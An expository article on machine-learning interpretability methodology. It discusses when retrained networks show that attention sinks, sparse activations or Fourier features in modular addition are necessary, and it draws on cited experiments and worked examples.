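Two networks can have the same score on the usual test and behave very differently elsewhere. In *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024) compared image classifiers trained with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a relative of Adam. On each of seven datasets, the three optimizers gave similar accuracy on ordinary test images. They differed much more on images with random noise or small changes designed to cause mistakes. These are the average accuracies on the altered images for three of the datasets:

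| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |

SGD did best on all seven. Ma and colleagues attribute this to information in the images that has little bearing on the correct answer. Training determines how a network should use relevant information, but puts few limits on what it does with the rest.

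A linear model with two inputs shows the problem. Suppose the correct output is always $x_1$, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) both give perfect predictions whenever $x_2 = 0$, so no test on such data can distinguish them. But if someone changes the input by a small distance $\epsilon$, the output can change by up to $\epsilon$ with the first set of weights and up to $2.24\epsilon$ with the second. Someone who compares optimizers only by test accuracy could therefore judge two networks equally good when one is much more fragile.

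Wang's language models are a similar case. At 124 million parameters, the average loss was 3.366 with a sink logit and 3.365 with a gate that closes on short value vectors. When Wang added a fairly high dose of interference to the shortest value vectors, the loss rose by 0.13 nats in the sink-logit model and 4.40 in the gated one, compared with 2.63 in the ordinary model. Strong interference makes short vectors longer, so the gate lets them through. Wang tested only one seed of each model, but the difference is very large.

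A network can also perform better without the structure. When Darcet and colleagues added registers to DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images, its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.7%, but its score for finding objects without labels rose from 11.7 to 27.1. On the same object-finding test, DINOv2 improved from 35.3 to 55.4, while OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Fesser and colleagues found a smaller gain, using three seeds per setup. Registers left ImageNet accuracy at about 69.3% but raised the average score for labelling regions of a picture from 0.438 to 0.499.

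Rare failures are particularly easy to miss in an average loss. If a model's loss rises by one nat on one token in 200 and is unchanged on the rest, its average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, which can be within a reasonable equivalence margin. The best additional tests depend on what the structure is supposed to do. For attention sinks, they might include long texts and texts where most of the context is irrelevant.

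### Several changes at once

A retrained network often differs from the original in more ways than the researcher intended to test. SoLU models, for example, have a new activation function and an extra LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the full SoLU model, so the activation function probably accounts for only part of the increase.

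The image models that Fesser and colleagues trained lack some controls of this kind. The two models with the penalty also started with LayerScale, a learned multiplier on each block's output, set to 1 instead of 0.0001. The researchers didn't train an ordinary or gated model with the larger value. The model with only the global pathway and penalty reached just 54.9% accuracy, which could therefore result from losing the broadcasting sinks, from the penalty or from the different starting value. The combined model had the same starting value and reached 60.6%, so the starting value alone probably doesn't explain the low accuracy. The researchers also trained each model with only one seed and stopped halfway through a 100-epoch schedule, when the learning rate was still more than half its peak.

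Added parameters are another common difference. The gate in these image models has 25.2 million parameters, roughly 8% of the model. A sink logit adds only one parameter per head, or 144 in Wang's 124-million-parameter model, so extra capacity can't plausibly explain its effect.

Tuning one setup more than the other can create a match in loss or hide one. If a researcher tries ten learning rates for the changed setup but keeps the existing one for the original, the changed setup has an unfair advantage. Elhage and colleagues used the ordinary model's hyperparameters for SoLU, so any bias probably worked against SoLU, which makes it more convincing that SoLU matched the ordinary model's loss.

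Reporting only the variants that worked can make a worse model seem as good as the original. Suppose a researcher trains 20 variants without sinks, one run each. All of them are truly 0.009 nats worse than the original, and the seed changes the loss with a standard deviation of 0.005. On average, the best of the 20 runs will look about 0.0093 nats better than it is, so it will seem to match the original. Searching through many variants is reasonable, since one good model is enough to refute the claim that the task requires sinks. But the researcher has to train the best variant again with new seeds and use only those runs to estimate its performance.

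Failed variants are also worth reporting because they show how much a result depends on the details. Fesser and colleagues describe two earlier versions of their penalty that failed. The network could satisfy them by shrinking the whole attention output instead of changing what it carried. In one run that started from trained models, accuracy fell from about 66% to between 0.2% and 2.4% within an epoch. These versions also used a penalty ten times as strong, which may have contributed to the failure.

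### Redundant cues

The remove-and-retrain test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* deletes supposedly important parts of the input and trains a new network on the rest. Its main weakness is also substitution, because the new network can use a cue that the old one ignored.

Imagine a task where either of two cues, a shape or a colour, is enough for 95% accuracy. A network that uses only the shape fails on inputs without it, but a network trained without the shape learns the colour and still gets 95%. The task therefore doesn't require the shape, even though the original network used it. Deleting both cues would show that the task requires at least one of them.

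Deletion can even introduce a new cue. If a method removes exactly a bird's pixels, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the hole. Accuracy then stays high although the original pixels are gone.

Ma and colleagues' experiments show that a network can be sensitive to information its task doesn't require. When they removed some of the fine detail from the training images, the resulting networks still classified the original test images well. But networks trained on the full images lost accuracy when the researchers added noise to the same kind of detail, and how much they lost depended on the optimizer.

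Researchers who retrain a network without an internal structure can handle redundancy in the same way, by blocking the known substitutes together. For a no-op, they would prevent the network from forming a sink and give it neither a gate nor an extra key. If performance falls, the network may need some way to do nothing, though the restrictions could also have made training harder for other reasons.

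### Checks before accepting a counterexample

The order below puts the checks that can rule out a counterexample first, and those that help explain it later.

1. Check that the new network has trained properly, since undertraining alone can explain a missing structure, and that its performance is within the margin set beforehand.
2. Look for the structure elsewhere, including in added tokens, extra keys, other layers and rotated coordinates. Use at least two measures, and apply one of them to what the next layer receives.
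3. Compare the networks on tests where the structure's suspected job would matter, as well as on the average loss.
4. If the new network came from a search over many variants, train it again with new seeds. Report how many variants failed.
5. Train a separate model for each part of a combined change. Match the number of parameters, and give both setups the same amount of tuning.
6. Find out whether the new network still does the structure's job. For a no-op sink, measure how often heads add almost nothing, then ablate whatever seems to have replaced the sink.
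7. Retrain with that replacement blocked. If the structure comes back, the replacement was probably doing its job. If the structure stays away, performance holds and no other substitute turns up, then the job itself may be unnecessary in these setups.
8. State the conclusion with its limits: which setups, which measure of performance, what margin and which definition of the structure. A failure at step 6 or 7 still leaves a valid counterexample to the claim that the task requires the structure, but not to the claim that it requires the job.

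## What to conclude when the structure persists

If a structure still forms after researchers change one condition, the original condition was not necessary for it. Guo and colleagues' network still formed an attention sink when they trained it with SGD, so Adam is not necessary for sinks to form. This reasoning holds even if the new network performs badly, because one network that has the structure without the condition is enough to show that the condition is unnecessary.

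When a structure persists across retrained variants, we can conclude that the task requires it only if the task is the only possible cause the variants share. Changing one condition at a time can't establish this. If either of two components can produce an attention sink, the sink will remain when only one is removed, and separate experiments will make both look irrelevant.

### Shared causes

Retrained networks usually share gradient descent, a residual stream, softmax attention and the training data. Any of these could produce the same structure in all of them, and repeating the experiment with the same shared cause helps very little. Suppose a structure has three equally likely explanations: every good network needs it, it forms in all networks with softmax and in no others, or it forms by chance in half of all networks. Researchers then train new networks, all of which perform well, and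 update the probabilities:

| Results so far | Task requires it | Softmax causes it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One network with softmax has the structure | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ten networks with softmax all have it | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Those ten, and one without softmax also has it | 99.95% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Those ten, and one without softmax lacks it | 0% | 99.95% | 0.05% |

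If the structure appears in ten retrained networks that all use softmax, chance is almost ruled out, but either the task or softmax could still explain it, because both explanations predict the structure in every one of those networks. Training even one network without softmax can help distinguish them. In real cases, the networks have more than one shared feature that could cause the structure, and testing each requires a variant that lacks it.

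### The sink circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token and a learned bias $b$ to every query. The attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ therefore contains the term $b \cdot (W_K x_j)$, where $W_K$ turns the hidden state $x_j$ into a key. This term doesn't depend on $i$, so a token for which it is large gets a higher score from every later token.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the term is much larger for the first token than for any other. The first feed-forward block gives the first position's vector huge values in three dimensions, and the key weights map those dimensions onto the direction of the query bias.

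They then altered the trained model and measured how much attention the second half of each 40-token text paid to the first position, averaged over the heads of the middle and late layers:

| Change to the trained model | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
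| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position vectors of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Key weights zeroed for the three large dimensions | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights zeroed for three random dimensions | 0.563 | 100% |
| First token's own embedding zeroed | 0.561 | 99.7% |

If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive 0.034. Swapping the processed signals therefore removes the sink there completely, while zeroing the query bias leaves the first position with seven times an even share. The last row shows that the sink depends on position rather than on which token is there.

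These are ablations, so they show what GPT-2's weights rely on. For other models, the paper cites earlier findings that many form strong sinks without a query bias, and that other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in transformers without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that each component is "individually dispensable". However, each component is missing from a different model, so this evidence alone doesn't show that a model could form sinks without any of them.

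### Four feed-forward designs

An experiment by Shangwen Sun and colleagues helps to fill this gap. They had traced the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to a few SwiGLU feed-forward blocks. For the affected dimensions, such a block computes approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\lambda$ is a large constant. A normalized state with 4,096 entries has length 64. If it points exactly along $s$, the square is 4,096, but if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, the square is only 41. The block therefore produces huge values for the few tokens that point in the right direction and ordinary values for the rest.

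This account could suggest that massive activations, and the sinks that rely on them, need SwiGLU. But both also formed when the group retrained their baseline with an older two-layer block, and they tested two more designs as well:

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two layers with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
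| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| More attention instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Sinks formed in all four models, so they don't need SwiGLU or any other kind of feed-forward block. Large activations also formed in all four, but the linear and attention-only models had to build them up gradually over many layers.

The attention-only model lacks nearly every component of the GPT-2 circuit, so its sinks must form in some other way. It has no feed-forward blocks. As a Llama-style model, it also has no query bias, and it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys instead of using learned position vectors.

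The experiment is much weaker evidence that good models require sinks. The linear and attention-only models are worse than the baseline by 0.21 and 0.07 nats, so they hardly count as good models. The only remaining new model uses GELU and shares its softmax, normalization, optimizer, data and head size with the baseline.

In another set of runs, the group varied head size, the number of entries per head, while keeping the total across all heads the same. The sink ratio was 52.1% with 16 heads of 256 entries and 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 entries. The group explains that a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Head size therefore strongly influences sinks, and the four feed-forward designs had it in common. Because perplexity also rose from 10.1 to 10.7 with the small heads, these runs don't show that good models can do without sinks.

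### From persistence to necessity

Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that the sink reflects a "structural computational necessity", which training meets with whatever components are available. This is a stronger claim than saying that sinks can form in several ways.

The transformers in this argument all use softmax attention, though they differ in their biases, feed-forward blocks and position encodings. When researchers changed the attention by adding gates or letting the weights sum to less than one, most of the sinks disappeared, in some cases with no loss of performance. The paper's first footnote lists gated attention and Mamba, a type of language model without attention, as examples of architectures with little or no sink. Sinks are therefore not necessary for language models in general.

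Two narrower claims remain possible. One is that good models with ordinary softmax attention need sinks, which Ran-Milo's theorem supports for one artificial task. The other is that good models need some way for a head to contribute almost nothing, such as a sink or a gate, depending on the architecture. The persistence of sinks is consistent with both claims, so it can't show which is correct. The GPT-2 paper says that it explains how the sink forms and that it doesn't settle what the sink is for.

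Removing the query bias failed to eliminate sinks because training can build them in other ways, whereas adding a gate worked because it takes away a reason for building them. Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that many architectural changes may fail to prevent sinks because training can rebuild them from other parts. This is a reasonable expectation for changes that remove one way of building a sink without removing the reason for it.

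### Training on random data

Researchers can also keep the setup and destroy the task. If the structure still forms, the task can't be what produces it.

Li, You and colleagues (2022) did this for sparse activations in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so in a transformer with random starting weights, about half the neurons in the feed-forward blocks are active for any given token. After training, an average of 2.7% were active in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in an image model. Activations became sparse at every depth and in models of many sizes. A natural explanation would be that the sparsity comes from the data, with each neuron detecting something that appears only rarely.

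The researchers then trained the image model on three kinds of meaningless data:

| Training data | Active neurons after training |
|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | Below 10% in every layer |
| Images made of random pixels | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random images with random labels, never repeated | About 10 to 20% in the middle layers |

Using data that never repeat matters because a network trained on a fixed set of random labels still has the task of memorizing them. Constantly supplying new noise removes that task too.

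These results show that sparse activations don't require natural images, meaningful labels or memorization. Finding sparsity in many good image classifiers is therefore little evidence that classification requires it, since networks with nothing to classify also become sparse. The data still have some effect on sparsity, because the middle layers were considerably denser with never-repeated noise than with real images.

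Good classifiers may still need sparsity even though it also forms in networks trained on random data. A structure can form for one reason and be essential for another. Showing that sparsity isn't needed would take an accurate network with dense activations. A BERT model that used tanh instead of ReLU didn't become sparse, but it was significantly less accurate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training process, and a short calculation supports them. Let the network's output be $f = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the input to neuron $j$ and $v_j$ contains its output weights. If the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert f - y\rVert^2$ for a target $y$, the slope for an active neuron $i$ is

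$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_j) - y\Big)$$

At the start of training, the output weights are random, with mean zero, and independent of the target, so every term except the neuron's own averages to zero. This leaves $\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2\,p_i$, which is positive for any target, so gradient descent initially tends to push every active neuron towards zero. The argument no longer applies once the output weights have adapted to the targets, and it doesn't explain why the share of active neurons falls as low as 3%.

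A comparable control for attention sinks would be to train a language model on random tokens. The result would be harder to interpret, because random text could itself lead the model to form sinks, as Rizwan and colleagues suggest for their random filler.

### Fourier features in modular addition

In modular addition, theory helps explain why a structure persists. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. With $p=12$, this is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

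Trained networks usually solve the task with waves, or Fourier features. A neuron's weight for the number $a$ is close to $\cos(2\pi k a/p + \phi)$, where $k$ is a whole-number frequency and $\phi$ a phase. Together, the neurons can give each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. For $p=59$ and a single frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.994. With all 29 frequencies, the correct answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

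*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports these waves in all its training runs with random starting weights. With $p=23$ and 512 neurons, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The starting weights determined which frequency each neuron got, because within each neuron the frequency that started out largest and with the best-aligned phases outgrew the others.

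The waves also appear across architectures. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained ordinary feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers, using many training settings and values of $p$ (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025). Single-frequency waves fit the vast majority of first-layer neurons well. The number of frequencies varied much more. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every frequency, but adding either embeddings or depth reduced the number to a handful.

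### A solution without waves

Despite this persistence, modular addition doesn't require Fourier features, as a simple construction shows. Write $s$ for the ordinary sum $a+b$ and let neuron $j$ compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-j)$. The combination

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-k-1)$$

equals 1 if $s=k$ and 0 for every other whole number. For $p=23$, the sums 5 and 28 both have the remainder 5, so the network adds the combinations for $k=5$ and $k=28$ to get the score for answer 5. Doing the same for each answer gives the correct one a score of 1 and all others 0. This takes 45 neurons, whose input weights lie on straight lines instead of waves. It would fit easily into the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained, and larger output weights would bring its loss as close to zero as desired.

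The repeated appearance of waves therefore reflects which solutions training finds. In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation based on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score. Among networks with weights of a given total size, training with a weak penalty on that size tends to favor those with a large margin. They proved that a network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function reaches the largest possible margin only if each neuron has a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

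The proof covers every setting of the weights, but it applies only to networks with the largest margin, and networks with only a handful of frequencies also solve the task. It also measures the size of the weights by summing the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. Ordinary weight decay sums squares, and He and colleagues call the use of cubes non-standard.

### Where the waves come from

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead. If $a$ is fixed at 3, the correct answer is always $b$ moved three places around the circle. Each value of $a$ corresponds to a shift of this kind, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all of these shifts. As a result, while the weights are small, each frequency develops almost independently. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the (complex) strengths of one frequency in a neuron's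 weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the output, then

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx C\,w\,\bar v - \lambda u$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\bar v$ is the complex conjugate of $v$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Similar equations hold for $v$ and $w$. Each strength grows with the product of the other two, so a frequency with a head start pulls further ahead, and weight decay shrinks the neurons that grow too slowly.

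This theory predicts that destroying the task removes the cause of the waves. If a share $\alpha$ of the training labels is random, the average push towards waves is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ and reaches zero when all labels are random. In runs with 10% random labels, the neurons with the clearest waves grew almost entirely because of the correctly labelled examples. Fourier features therefore depend on the task in a way that sparse activations do not.

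The training settings matter too. Without weight decay, the network learned all its training examples, including those with random labels, but got 0% of the unseen pairs right. With a small amount of weight decay, it got nearly all of them right.

### Clocks, pizzas and one algorithm or several

Even networks that all use waves might combine them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two algorithms. Both place $a$ and $b$ on a circle, at the angles $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$. The Clock adds the angles. The Pizza adds the two points as vectors, which gives

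$$2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\; \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, 3 and 5 are at 90° and 150°. The Clock adds these angles to get 240°, which is 8. The Pizza gets a vector that points to 120°, half of 240°, so later steps have to double the angle. The vector's length depends on the distance between the inputs. Opposite numbers such as 0 and 6 cancel out, so a network needs other frequencies to handle them.

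Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with learned attention use the Clock, while those with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight, use the Pizza. This difference looked like a counterexample to the idea that networks trained on the same task learn the same solution.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the supposed Clock networks also add vectors. They examined the original Clock and Pizza models and hundreds of newly trained networks. With both kinds of attention, all the first-layer feed-forward neurons of one frequency together arranged the input pairs in a flat disc, as vector addition would. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. By contrast, a network that received the two embeddings side by side produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four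 dimensions.

Whether the structure "persists" therefore depends on how broadly a researcher describes it:

| Description | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| A particular neuron has frequency 3 | No, it depends on the seed |
| The network uses every frequency | Only in some architectures |
| The first layer forms a disc | With either kind of attention, but not if the embeddings enter side by side |
| First-layer neurons are single-frequency waves | In nearly all the networks |

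Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the structure even more broadly. They treat the disc and the torus as one class because adding the two points on their circles turns the torus into the disc. All the architectures they tested belong to this class. But so does any network whose first-layer neurons are waves of this kind, because each neuron's input is a linear function of the four coordinates of the torus. The shared class therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons are waves. It also obscures a real difference, since the torus separates the pairs (0, 6) and (1, 7), which have different sums, while the disc maps them to the same point.

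McCracken and colleagues propose a common algorithm modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They say each neuron is active for a group of possible answers, and combining the groups from several frequencies identifies the correct one. This description covers the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention. They also say the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $p$, which is true of the deeper networks and those with learned embeddings. The simplest networks use every frequency, so this part isn't universal, and the researchers don't know why the number changes.
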